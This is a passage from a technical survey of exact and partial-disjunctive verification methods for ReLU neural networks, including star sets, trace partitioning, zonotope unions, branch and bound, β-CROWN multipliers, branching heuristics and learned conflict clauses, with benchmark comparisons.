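The exact star method was on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex, but it ran on 90 cores, while Reluplex did not use parallel computing. In one case, the star method took 790 seconds on a single core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how easily the separate pieces can be distributed over many processors. *NNV* later compared the tools using four cores for each. The exact star method settled property 3 on all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds, compared with 28,454 for Reluplex.

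Keeping the inputs in the star also makes it possible to recover the inputs that cause a violation. On the network with 421 final stars, 60 reached outputs that violated the property. Collecting their inequalities on α gave the complete set of violating inputs in about one second.

Bak and colleagues then showed how much the implementation affects the results. They tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, a total of 180 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case on a laptop. Processing the pieces layer by layer settled about 90 cases. Following one path to the end before starting the next settled about 120, mainly because it finds violations early.

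The next improvements avoid some of the linear programs in step 3. nnenum stores one sample point with each star. If the sample's pre-activation is positive, a single linear program can determine whether negative values are also possible. nnenum also stores a zonotope around each star, with the same centre and basis vectors but without the guards. If the zonotope already shows that a pre-activation has only one sign, nnenum needs no linear program. With both shortcuts, nnenum settled about 145 cases. It settled all 180 when it also computed the bounds for a whole layer in advance, shrank the zonotopes after each cut and ran 12 threads. The zonotopes are a convex abstraction that takes little computation, and they settle many of the signs. They never decide the final answer, so the analysis stays exact.

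On the case with 338,600 paths, the original implementation explored the same number of paths as nnenum but took about 150 times as long. Other implementations are also slow. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), an exact star analysis of property 2 exceeded a 48-hour limit on three networks.

Convex analysis did not save much time on these networks. A single star proved 68 of the 180 cases, but path enumeration was also quick on all 68, and the largest difference was 3.1 seconds against 1.2. Property 1, the limit of 1,500 introduced earlier, is the exception. On one network the score never reaches 1, so even a very loose bound proves the property. Neurify, which starts with loose bounds and refines them, was faster on this property for every network than path enumeration, which follows every path even when the outputs are far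 from the forbidden set.

Bak and colleagues admit that they may have fitted their improvements to this benchmark. Its networks also have only five inputs, which makes them a favourable case. Tran and colleagues looked for the largest change per pixel that they could prove harmless for one MNIST image. On a network with 140 neurons, the exact analysis proved changes of up to 0.0058 harmless, compared with 0.0048 for the best convex method, but ran out of memory on larger changes. On four networks with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it exceeded the one-hour time limit. Bak and colleagues could analyse image networks with thousands of neurons if the permitted change was small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks. By 2024, nnenum itself combined star sets with several levels of abstraction, including linear bounds similar to those of DeepPoly, according to *The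 Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

### Fewer binary variables in the last layer

The mixed-integer encoding normally uses one binary variable for every unstable neuron. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that the last hidden layer needs fewer. Suppose the solver minimises w1·y1 + … + wn·yn, where each yi = ReLU(ai). If wi is positive, the solver makes yi as small as the constraints yi ≥ 0 and yi ≥ ai allow, so yi equals ReLU(ai) without a binary variable. If wi is negative, the solver makes yi as large as it can, and the encoding needs a binary variable to keep yi from exceeding ReLU(ai). Maximisation reverses the two cases. The paper derives this by writing ReLU(a) as (a + |a|)/2 and examining the sign in front of each absolute value.

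In the second example network, all four ReLUs of the last hidden layer have weight 1. Minimising f therefore requires binary variables only for a1 and a2, two instead of six, while maximising f requires all six. Over the two problems, the last hidden layer needs four binary variables instead of eight. The claimed halving always refers to this total, because each neuron in the layer needs its variable in only one of the two problems. A robustness proof needs only the minimum, so it can save anywhere from none to all of the layer's binary variables, depending on the weights.

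Xu, Zhang and Du also claim that, if P ≠ NP, each unstable neuron in the earlier layers needs its own binary variable. This is too strong, because halving the number of binary variables would still leave exponentially many cases and so would not contradict P ≠ NP. A saving is also possible in any layer that contains both ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), which can share one binary variable because ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t. More plausibly, no general rule based only on the signs of the weights can remove variables from earlier layers, since those neurons affect the output through later ReLUs.

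The measured gains are moderate. Xu, Zhang and Du compared the two encodings on ten small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. SART settled one to six more images per network. Average times fell by 1.8% to 23.5% with timeouts included, and by 10.0% to 34.4% without them. On seven hard cases with a limit of 20,000 seconds, times fell by 21% to 61%.

The verifier LayerABS extends the idea to earlier layers by treating each one as the last layer when computing its bounds. It first runs DeepPoly, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if the result is still undecided. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, LayerABS timed out on 25 of 100 images, while MIPVerify, an established mixed-integer verifier, timed out on 47. With the standard encoding in place of SART, LayerABS timed out on 26, so nearly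 all of its improvement over MIPVerify on this network comes from how it combines convex bounds with partial exact encodings.

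## Keeping a limited number of cases

An analyser can keep a few cases separate and merge the rest. This is a compromise between path enumeration, which keeps every case separate, and convex analysis, which merges the cases at every layer. Program analysts needed it because an ordinary program with a few dozen if-statements has too many paths to follow one by one.

### Unions and partitions in program analysis

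Rival and Mauborgne, in *The Trace Partitioning Abstract Domain* (2007), give a short program in which merging does harm:

```
if x < 0: sgn = -1    else: sgn = 1
y = x / sgn
```

The division is safe because sgn is never 0. But interval analysis joins −1 and 1 into [−1, 1], which contains 0, and reports a possible division by zero. Octagons and polyhedra give the same false alarm, since every convex set that contains −1 and 1 also contains 0.

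One remedy is disjunctive completion, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1979. It extends an abstract domain with finite unions of its elements, so sgn now lies in [−1, −1] ∪ [1, 1]. The analysis does not record which branch produced each member of a union, and the definition includes no rule for when to merge members. A domain with n elements can have up to 2^n unions, and a ReLU that cuts every member of a union in two doubles the number of members.

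Partitioning instead gives each case a label and joins sets that have the same label, so there are never more cases than labels. In dynamic partitioning, which François Bourdoncle proposed in 1992, the analyser chooses the division while it runs. For a function, it can keep separate results for separate sets of argument values. Those sets are the labels, and cases merge when the analyser makes the division coarser.

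In trace partitioning, the label describes how the program reached the current line. Mauborgne and Rival, in *Trace Partitioning in Abstract Interpretation Based Static Analyzers* (2005), describe the version they built into Astrée. A label is a stack of entries such as "took the true branch at line 1" or "ran the loop at line 30 exactly twice". A partition opens at one line and closes at a later one, where the analyser joins the cases that differ only in that entry. In the program above, it is enough to open a partition at the if-statement and close it after the division. Closing partitions early matters because each open one at least doubles the computation.

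An entry can also record a value, such as "v was 3 at line 8". Astrée decides during the analysis whether to use such entries, because splitting on an integer with an unknown range could create a huge number of cases for no gain. *Partitioning abstractions* (Rival, 2023) lists state partitioning and trace partitioning as separate techniques. Two executions can reach a line with the same values through different branches, and only a label that records history can separate them.

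Choosing the partition is still a research problem for ordinary programs. *Trace Partitioning as an Optimization Problem* (Babu, Bardin and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that can prove some properties that leading software model checkers cannot.

For a ReLU network, path enumeration amounts to trace partitioning that splits into cases at every unstable neuron and never merges them. A convex analysis merges the cases immediately after each split.

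### Two sets or three in the second example network

In the second example network, a different choice of cases gives the exact lower bound with three sets, while path enumeration used six. The reachable values of u form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two segments of length 2 along the axes. The fourth case, the point (0, 0), lies in all three. Each piece is convex, and f is at least 1 on each. As with the SART encoding, minimising f requires no cuts in the last layer, so these three sets are enough.

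If the analyser may keep only two sets, it has to merge two of the pieces:

- Merging the triangle with the segment along the u1 axis gives the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). It contains the point (1, 0.5), where f = 0.5.
- Merging the two segments gives the convex hull of all three pieces, which contains (1, 1), where f = 0. Keeping the original triangle as a second set therefore achieves nothing.

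Trace partitioning on the sign of a1 alone produces the better of these merges, because the triangle and the segment along the u1 axis are both in the active branch, while the other segment is in the inactive one.

Splitting the input at x2 = 0 gives an even better lower bound on f. When x2 ≥ 0, a2 is at least as large as a1, and the hull of the reachable u has corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0.5, 0.5). The smallest value of f on this hull is 2/3, at the point (1/3, 1). The hull for x2 ≤ 0 is the mirror image of this one.

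| Sets kept after the first layer | Lower bound for f |
|---|---|
| One convex hull | 0 |
| Two, after merging the segments | 0 |
| Two, after merging the triangle with a segment | 0.5 |
| Two, from splitting the input at x2 = 0 | 0.67 |
| Three | 1 |

### Bounded unions in AI2

AI2 can keep a union of at most N zonotopes. At a join, it puts all the zonotopes into one list. While the list has more than N members, it replaces two of them with a single zonotope that contains both. It picks the pair whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. This rule is greedy because it takes the closest pair at each step, regardless of how that affects later merges.

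In the second example network, the bounding boxes of the three pieces are centred at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The centre of the triangle's box is about 0.71 from the centre of each segment's box, and the centres of the segments' boxes are about 1.41 apart. Applied to these exact pieces, the rule would merge the triangle with a segment, which is the better choice. But the rule depends only on the positions of the boxes, not on the later layers or the property to be proved.

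Gehr and colleagues list values of N from 2 to 128 in their set-up but report results only up to 64. On the MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, 64 zonotopes proved 45 of the 60 brightening properties, compared with 43 for a single zonotope. They also report that 64 zonotopes proved more properties at each of the four brightness levels where one zonotope had failed to prove them all. That would require a total of at least 47, so one of the two statements must be wrong. Either way, the gain is small compared with the gain from replacing boxes with one zonotope. The average time per property rose but stayed within a few minutes.

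These unions still compared well with the exact methods of the time. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, 64 zonotopes proved 57 of 60 properties, while Reluplex proved 3 within its limit of one hour per property.

Some of the benefit may only have made up for AI2's imprecise join. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example that AI2 can prove with two zonotopes but not with one. The difference between the two scores is

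4.1 − 2·ReLU(x1 − 3·x2 + 1) − 0.3·x2,

and the task is to show that it stays positive for inputs between 0 and 1. The pre-activation runs from −2 to 2, so the chord gives ReLU(x1 − 3·x2 + 1) ≤ 0.5·(x1 − 3·x2 + 1) + 1. Substituting this gives a lower bound of 1.1 − x1 + 2.7·x2, which is at least 0.1. DeepZ uses the same chord, so it proves the property with a single zonotope.

### Splitting the angle of a rotation

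Inputs can also be partitioned by a parameter that generates them, such as the angle of a rotation. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove that a network with 610 hidden neurons recognises a handwritten 3 at every angle between −45 and 65 degrees, even if each pixel first changes by up to 0.001. The rotated image depends on the angle in a complicated way, because each new pixel is a weighted average of several old ones. Interval analysis of the rotation program gives a range for each pixel, and DeepPoly then analyses the network on the resulting box.

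One box for the whole range of angles contains far too many images that are not rotations of the original. The analysis therefore divides the range into batches and runs DeepPoly once for each. It subdivides each batch, runs the interval analysis on every part, and encloses the results in one box, which it passes to the network.

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for the rotation | Time for the network | Proved |
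|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The analysis in the second row fails because even a tight box around all the rotated images contains too many other images. In the third row, interval arithmetic is too imprecise even over the half degree that each batch covers. The last row uses 66,000 short interval analyses to keep the number of DeepPoly runs at 220. Merging the 300 parts of a batch loses little precision because their angles are close.

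Singh and colleagues call this a form of trace partitioning. The labels are ranges of the angle, and the analysis merges the cases within each batch just before the first layer. The result covers only one image and one network, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Learning when to split

Anderson and colleagues built a verifier called Charon that chooses the number of cases separately for each input region. It works recursively:

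1. Search the region by gradient descent for the input x* at which the correct label has the smallest lead over its rivals. If the lead is 0 or less, x* is a counterexample, and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, choose boxes or zonotopes and the number of them to keep in a union. Run the analysis, and stop if it proves the property.
3. If it does not, cut the region in two along one input and apply the procedure to both parts.

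A learned policy makes the choices in steps 2 and 3 from four numbers: the lead at x*, the gradient's size there, the distance from x* to the region's centre, and the region's average side length. The cut can divide the region along its longest side or along the input with the most influence on the score, and it passes through the centre, x* or a point between them. Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network using Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning parameters when each trial takes a long time.

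Gradient descent can miss a counterexample no matter how small the region becomes, so the procedure might never stop. Anderson and colleagues therefore also let it stop when the lead at x* is at most a small positive number δ. The procedure then always terminates, and it either proves the property or returns an input that violates the property or comes within δ of doing so.

Anderson and colleagues compared Charon with their own reimplementation of AI2, because they had no access to the original. They used 602 brightening problems from seven networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time. Charon solved 59.7% more problems than AI2 with 64 zonotopes and 84.7% more than AI2 with one. By these figures, AI2 solved about 16% more problems with 64 zonotopes than with one, although with 64 it timed out on every problem for the convolutional network. On problems that both tools solved,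 Charon was 6.15 times as fast as AI2 with 64 zonotopes and 1.12 times as fast as AI2 with one.

The comparison overstates what better case splitting contributed, because "solved" includes finding a counterexample, which AI2 cannot do. Charon refuted 123 of the 585 problems for fully connected networks. The evidence that learning helps is also indirect. ReluVal, which splits inputs by a fixed rule, solved between 35% and 70% of the true properties that Charon proved, but the two verifiers also use different abstract domains. Testing a version of Charon with a fixed policy would have isolated the effect of learning.

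### Grouping input regions by activation pattern

Some properties concern the whole input space, not just a small region around one input as robustness does. For example, a classifier is causally fair with respect to age if changing only a person's age never changes the result. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that proves this property region by region. Libra limits the number of undecided neurons in each region instead of the number of sets.

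The user sets two limits, U and L. Libra starts with the whole input space and runs a fast convex analysis forwards. If only one class is possible in a region, the region is fair. If at most U neurons are unstable, Libra saves the region for an exact analysis. Otherwise, it halves the region along an input other than age, or sets the region aside if its sides have already shrunk to L.

Libra then groups the saved regions by activation pattern, which lists only the neurons whose state is known. A region with more known neurons can join a group with fewer, as long as their states agree. For each group, an exact analysis runs backwards from every output class to the inputs that produce it, following at most 2^U paths. Libra then removes age from the resulting regions. If the regions for two classes overlap, two people who differ only in age can get different answers.

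Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a loan network that has four hidden neurons and two inputs, the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to [0, 1]. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, Libra saves the amounts from 0 to 0.5, where three neurons have a known state, and from 0.5 to 0.75, where two do. The two regions form one group, so one backward analysis covers both. This analysis finds that age affects the decision for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. Libra sets aside amounts above 0.75 and reaches no conclusion about whether age affects the decision there.

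Grouping can greatly reduce the number of backward analyses. On a network with 10 hidden neurons that predicts income from census data, Libra stored 1,136 regions but needed only 77 backward analyses. This run, with U = 4 and boxes for the forward analysis, covered 88% of the input space in 34 minutes. The next table shows results with symbolic propagation, which is more precise than boxes.

| Hidden neurons | Covered with U = 4 | Time | Covered with U = 10 | Time |
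|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.1% | 19 min | 100% | 56 min |
| 12 | 72.3% | 24 min | 99.1% | 1 h 14 min |
| 20 | 51.0% | 15 min | 89.3% | over 13 h |
| 40 | 34.6% | 7 min | 37.2% | 11 h 32 min |
| 45 | 42.0% | 10 min | 49.6% | 3 h 23 min |

On the network with 40 neurons, raising U from 4 to 10 multiplied the time by about 100 and added less than three percentage points of coverage. Most of the remaining regions evidently had more than ten unstable neurons.

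The size of the region matters more than the size of the network. On a network with 320 hidden neurons, Libra covered between 0% and 24% of the whole input space, depending on the forward analysis. When Urban and colleagues restricted the analysis to groups of people who make up about 1% of the input space or less, Libra covered at least 97.9% of that smaller space. But the forward analysis alone proved all of this, because it found only one possible class in each covered region and so left no cases for the exact analysis.

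### Why a budget set in advance runs out

A union of 64 zonotopes can represent all the cases for only six neurons, since 2^6 = 64. Increasing the limit to about a million would raise this to 20 neurons, but a network with nine layers of 200 neurons can have hundreds of unstable ones. Once AI2 has 64 zonotopes, a neuron that cuts all of them creates 64 more, so AI2 must do 64 merges to stay within the limit. The two halves of a zonotope that AI2 has just cut often lie close together, so the greedy rule may merge them again immediately.

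In an ordinary program, closing partitions early helps to avoid this growth. The program may never use sgn again after dividing by it, so the analyser can stop tracking which branch set it. In a fully connected layer, each output usually feeds every neuron of the next layer, so there is no obvious early point at which a neuron's state stops mattering.

A fixed number of cases works better when a single quantity causes most of the imprecision. With rotation, for example, all the cases lie along one axis, so doubling the range of angles only doubles the number of batches. The same approach fails for independent changes to the pixels of an MNIST image, since halving the range of each of its 784 pixels would produce 2^784 boxes. The analyser then has to find the few splits the proof needs, and limiting their number does not help it choose them.

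## Splitting only where a proof fails

Branch and bound is a disjunctive analysis that splits only when needed. It first bounds the output with a convex analysis. If the bound is too weak, it splits the problem into two cases and tries again on each. It stops splitting a case once the convex bound proves it, whereas path enumeration splits at every unstable neuron it meets. Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound.

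### The loop

Suppose the analyser has to prove that f ≥ t on an input set X. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the procedure with two exchangeable parts, an approximate verifier that computes bounds and a rule that selects the next ReLU:

1. Put X on a waiting list, without any splits.
2. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on f. Drop the subproblem if the bound is at least t, or if no input satisfies all its splits.
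3. Otherwise, run the network on some input in X, such as the one where the linear bound is lowest. If f < t there, stop, because this input is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron with pre-activation a. Put two subproblems on the list, one with the extra constraint a ≥ 0 and one with a ≤ 0.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty. The property then holds.

In the second example network, take t = 1, the exact minimum. The first lower bound is 0, so the analyser splits on a1. If a1 ≤ 0, then u1 = 0 and |u1 − 1| is exactly 1. The rest of f cannot be negative, so f ≥ 1. This half needs no further split, although a2 is still unstable in it. If a1 ≥ 0, the bound is at most 0.5, the value found earlier for the triangle merged with a segment, so the analyser splits on a2. For a2 ≤ 0, the same argument applies with u2 in place of u1. For a2 ≥ 0, linear lower bounds with slope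 1 for ReLU(1 − u1) and ReLU(1 − u2), and slope 0 for the other two ReLUs, give

f ≥ 2 − u1 − u2 = 3 + 2·x1 ≥ 1.

Two splits and three final subproblems complete the proof. Path enumeration cut the same input set into six pieces.

The loop is sound if the convex analysis is sound. Every input satisfies a ≥ 0 or a ≤ 0, so the two new subproblems together cover the one they replace. Each input in X is therefore always in a subproblem that the analyser has proved or one still on the list.

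The loop is also complete when it splits on neurons. Splitting on a neuron makes it stable in both halves, so a network with n ReLUs allows at most n splits in a row and at most 2^n final subproblems. In the worst case, every neuron in a subproblem is fixed, and a linear program finds the exact minimum, as in path enumeration. Either this minimum is at least t, or the input that attains it is a counterexample.

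If an analyser runs out of time, the smallest lower bound over all current subproblems is still a sound lower bound on f. *Beta-CROWN* uses this to turn its complete verifier into a more precise incomplete one.

### Splitting a neuron or an input

The analyser can split the input box instead of a neuron. In the first example network, the linear upper bound on f is 1.5 and the exact maximum is 1. Splitting on neuron a leaves f = x1 in one half and f = x2 in the other, so one split gives the exact bound.

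Halving x1 helps less. For x1 ≤ 0.5, the pre-activation a runs from −1 to 0.5 and the bound is 7/6. For x1 ≥ 0.5, it runs from −0.5 to 1, so the chord has slope 2/3 and

f ≤ 2/3·(x1 − x2 + 0.5) + x2 = 2/3·x1 + 1/3·x2 + 1/3 ≤ 4/3.

The bound for the whole box is the larger of the two, 4/3. Further halving improves it slowly. On a square of side s at the corner (1, 1), a runs from −s to s and the bound is 1 + s/2, so proving f ≤ 1.01 with squares requires a side of at most 0.02 at that corner. No number of halvings proves f ≤ 1, because the ReLU bends along the line x1 = x2 and every box at that corner contains inputs on both sides of the line. Splitting inputs alone is therefore incomplete, but it terminates if the property holds with some margin, since the error shrinks with the boxes.

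*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) rejects input splitting because of the curse of dimensionality. Halving each of d inputs once gives 2^d boxes. With five inputs that is only 32, and splitting inputs is often better than splitting neurons. Halving one input can narrow the intervals of all the neurons, while splitting a neuron makes only that neuron linear. Each half also remains a box, so the analyser has no extra constraints to track.

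*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) lists results for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound. By splitting the input, the verifier proved 138 ACAS Xu properties in a total of 281 seconds. This took about 7.2 million subproblems, which is practical only because a GPU can bound thousands of boxes in parallel.

### Split constraints in back-substitution

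Neuron splits complicate bound propagation. Back-substitution ends by maximising a linear expression over the input box, and a split constraint such as a ≥ 0 cuts off part of that box. Ignoring the constraint keeps the result sound but can make it useless.

The output d − c of the first example network shows how bad this can be. Its exact maximum is 1, which DeepPoly finds without splitting. In the half where a ≥ 0, the neuron c equals x1 − x2, so d − c = 2·x2 − x1. Over the whole box, this expression reaches 2 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, where a is negative, so the split has worsened the bound from 1 to 2. No unstable neuron remains in this half, so further splitting cannot improve the bound, and the verifier is no longer complete.

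β-CROWN, the method from *Beta-CROWN*, solves this with Lagrange multipliers. For a split a ≥ 0, it chooses a number β ≥ 0 and adds β·a to the expression it wants to bound from above. The added term is never negative in this half, so the result is still an upper bound there. In the example,

d − c ≤ 2·x2 − x1 + β·(x1 − x2) = (2 − β)·x2 + (β − 1)·x1.

The maximum over the box is 2 with β = 0, 1.5 with β = 0.5, and the exact value, 1, with β = 1. For a split a ≤ 0 the term is −β·a, and for lower bounds both signs are reversed. In a deeper network, back-substitution adds the term when it reaches the split neuron's layer, then carries it through the remaining steps to the inputs. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can tune the multipliers together with the slopes from α-CROWN.

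(The paper illustrates the problem with inputs x and y in [−1, 1], where bound propagation cannot use the constraint x − y ≥ 0 to bound x + y. This is an unlucky choice, because x + y runs from −2 to 2 with or without the constraint.)

The analyser can also use the multipliers to detect subproblems that contain no inputs. In the second example network, a1 and a2 cannot both exceed 1, since their sum is at most 1. If a subproblem requires both to exceed 1, the analyser can subtract β·(a1 − 1) + β·(a2 − 1) from the expression for its lower bound. The subtracted sum is at most −β on the whole input box, so the lower bound rises by at least β. Increasing β raises the bound without limit, so the analyser can discard the subproblem.

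With the best multipliers and slopes, β-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. It can give a tighter bound if it also optimises the bounds of the hidden neurons. But Zhou and colleagues point out that, in practice, implementations compute those bounds once at the start and then optimise only the final layer, because there are too many hidden neurons to update in every subproblem. *Beta-CROWN* reports that branch and bound was up to three orders of magnitude faster with β-CROWN than with a linear-programming solver.

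### Choosing the neuron

The order of the splits can change the number of subproblems exponentially. A network can compute the maximum of d inputs by repeatedly taking the larger of two values, which gives it d − 1 unstable neurons. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the analyser has to prove that the maximum is at most 1.

- If it splits the neurons from first to last, each split removes one input from the comparison and leaves the same kind of problem on both sides. This leads to 2^(d−1) final subproblems.
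- If it starts with the last neuron, which compares xd with the maximum of all the others, the inactive half is finished immediately. The output there is xd, which is at most 1. Only the active half needs more splits, and the search ends with d subproblems.

For 20 inputs, that is the difference between 524,288 subproblems and 20.

BaBSR, a widely used rule, estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Much of the possible improvement comes from the constant in the chord, −u·l/(u − l), multiplied by the neuron's weight in the back-substituted expression. Splitting the neuron removes this constant. For the maximum of three inputs, the upper bound before any split is 1.9. The last neuron contributes 0.6 to the error of 0.9 and the first neuron 0.3, so this estimate correctly selects the last neuron.

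BaBSR's estimate takes little computation but ignores how a split affects the rest of the network. Filtered smart branching (FSB) therefore uses BaBSR only to shortlist splits. It then computes the actual bounds of both halves for each split on the list and keeps the split that gives the largest improvement.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats FSB as a one-step lookahead and extends it to two steps. The method simulates a second split after each candidate and scores the resulting subproblems. This takes too long to do everywhere, so they use it only near the top of the search, where a bad choice affects every later subproblem. One of their scores also rewards balance. If a split stabilises m neurons in one half and k in the other, the score is m·k/(m + k + 1), so nine and one gives 0.8, while five and five gives 2.3.

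In α,β-CROWN, lookahead improves modestly on FSB. It settled 619 properties instead of 617 on six image networks and cut average times by 8% to 22% on true properties that required splitting. In Marabou, it raised the number of settled properties on one benchmark from 30 to 47, but only to 36 when Davis and colleagues changed the setting they call depth from five to four or six. Lookahead also slows down easy problems. One took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

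Other work learns the splitting rule from data. Graph neural networks can predict good splits, but Davis and colleagues object that such a predictor needs training in advance and is usually specific to the kind of problem it was trained on. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead.

### Cuts

Tightening the bounds can shrink the search more than choosing better splits. Suppose each split closes the gap between the bound and the target by about the same amount, and the proof needs k successive splits on each branch. The search then ends with about 2^k subproblems. Halving the gap before splitting reduces this to about 2^(k/2), which for k = 20 means about a thousand subproblems instead of a million.

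One way to narrow the gap is to add cutting planes, or cuts, a standard tool of integer programming. A cut is a linear inequality that every real execution of the network satisfies but some points of the convex relaxation violate. The inequality c ≤ 1 − b, which came up earlier for the first example network, is such a cut. A multiplier μ ≥ 0 brings it into the bound in the same way as a split constraint:

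f = c + b ≤ c + b + μ·(1 − b − c).

With μ = 1 the right-hand side is 1, so the cut gives the exact bound without a split.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, made this work for cuts of any form with a method called GCP-CROWN. A cut may combine pre-activations, ReLU outputs and the binary variables of the mixed-integer encoding, from any layers of the network. Earlier versions of bound propagation could not include the binary variables, which many of the strongest classical cuts need. GCP-CROWN obtains cuts by running an ordinary mixed-integer solver on the CPU with branching switched off, while the GPU runs the branch-and-bound search. It was the first verifier to settle every property in the oval20 benchmark, averaging less than five seconds each.

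MN-BaB, a verifier that Ferrari and colleagues published in 2022, instead adds multi-neuron relaxations to branch and bound. In the results Zhou and colleagues list, it proved 19 of the 30 properties in the later oval22 benchmark, and β-CROWN proved 20. The two tools ran on different hardware, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the relaxation. According to Mao and colleagues, Ferrari and colleagues found that the multi-neuron relaxation works best when applied before splitting starts.

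### Learning from finished subproblems

A finished subproblem can also supply a cut. Suppose the analyser has proved the property wherever neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. No counterexample can have this pattern, so the analyser may exclude it everywhere. BICCOS, which α,β-CROWN uses, writes this as an inequality on the binary variables,

q1 + q2 − q3 ≤ 1,

where q = 1 stands for active. The left-hand side is 2 for the excluded pattern and at most 1 for all others. Unlike the cuts above, this one can exclude real inputs, but only inputs on which the property already holds.

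SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false assignments, have long recorded such conflicts as clauses: "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 2 is inactive, or neuron 3 is active". The verifier NeuralSAT applies this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, to ReLU networks. If a subproblem already has neurons 1 and 2 active, the clause forces neuron 3 to be active without a split.

A clause that lists every split leading to a finished subproblem is useless in the rest of the same search, because every subproblem elsewhere in the tree differs from the finished one in at least one split and so satisfies the clause automatically. The clause becomes useful only when the analyser removes splits that the proof did not need. PICID, the corresponding method in Marabou, does this with a certificate from linear programming that identifies the splits responsible for the contradiction.

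Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for such facts before the search begins. They fix each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, run a quick bound computation each time, and record which other neurons become stable. In the second example network, if the neuron with pre-activation u1 − 1 is active, then a1 ≥ 1. Since a1 + a2 ≤ 1, it follows that a2 ≤ 0, so the neuron with pre-activation a2 must be inactive. During the search, a SAT solver combines these implications, prunes subproblems that contradict them, and shortens the cuts from BICCOS and PICID.

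If a neuron is active in both cases of a split on another neuron, it is active on the whole input set. This deduction is sound with any sound bounds, because the two cases cover every input. Davis and colleagues mistakenly considered it unsound with α-CROWN bounds, so they did not use it in α,β-CROWN, but Davis and Wu do use it there.

The table shows how many true properties each verifier proved with and without the method, and the average number of subproblems it visited per proved property.

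| Verifier and benchmark | Proved without | Proved with | Subproblems without | Subproblems with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 1,724 | 795 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 16 | 13 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP (text) | 242 | 266 | 3,983 | 2,309 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 2,447 | 1,583 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 4,434 | 2,713 |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 9,096 | 2,652 |
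| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 1,684 | 1,763 |

The baselines already include PICID or BICCOS. Marabou gains much more than α,β-CROWN, which had fewer properties left to prove. On CNN-B-Adv, the average number of subproblems fell by 71%, but the average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. The method does not help find counterexamples. On SafeNLP, Marabou found 575 with it and 596 without it, a difference Davis and Wu attribute to chance changes in search order.

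*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflicts from one search in later searches that ask related questions about the same network. A conflict stays valid if the new question shrinks the input set and adds no forbidden outputs, because shrinking a set cannot create a counterexample. When an analyst looks for the largest change per pixel that a network tolerates, conflicts from a large change therefore carry over to a smaller one, but not the other way round. Full-length clauses help here because the new search starts again from the root of the search tree. In Marabou, reusing conflicts made solving such series of questions up to 1.9 times as fast.

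### Clipping the input box

A proof that fails on a whole box often works on part of it. Suppose the task is to prove f ≤ 1.2 for the first example network. The linear upper bound 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 is at most 1.2 wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4, which proves the property for those inputs. The remaining inputs all have x1 and x2 above 0.4, so the analyser can shrink the box to [0.4, 1]².

On this smaller box, a ranges only from −0.6 to 0.6. The new linear bound is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.3, which reaches 1.3 at the corner. It proves the property wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 1.8, so the remaining inputs all lie in the box [0.8, 1]². The upper bound there is 1.1, which completes the proof without splitting. Halving the input ranges alternately, starting with x1, takes three splits.

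Zhou and colleagues build this idea into branch and bound with two procedures, both designed for GPUs:

- Relaxed clipping shrinks the box, as in the example. For each input, it sets all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and solves for the one that is left. The new box immediately tightens the bounds of all the neurons, because the analyser can evaluate their stored linear bounds on it. On one network, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new round of bound propagation.
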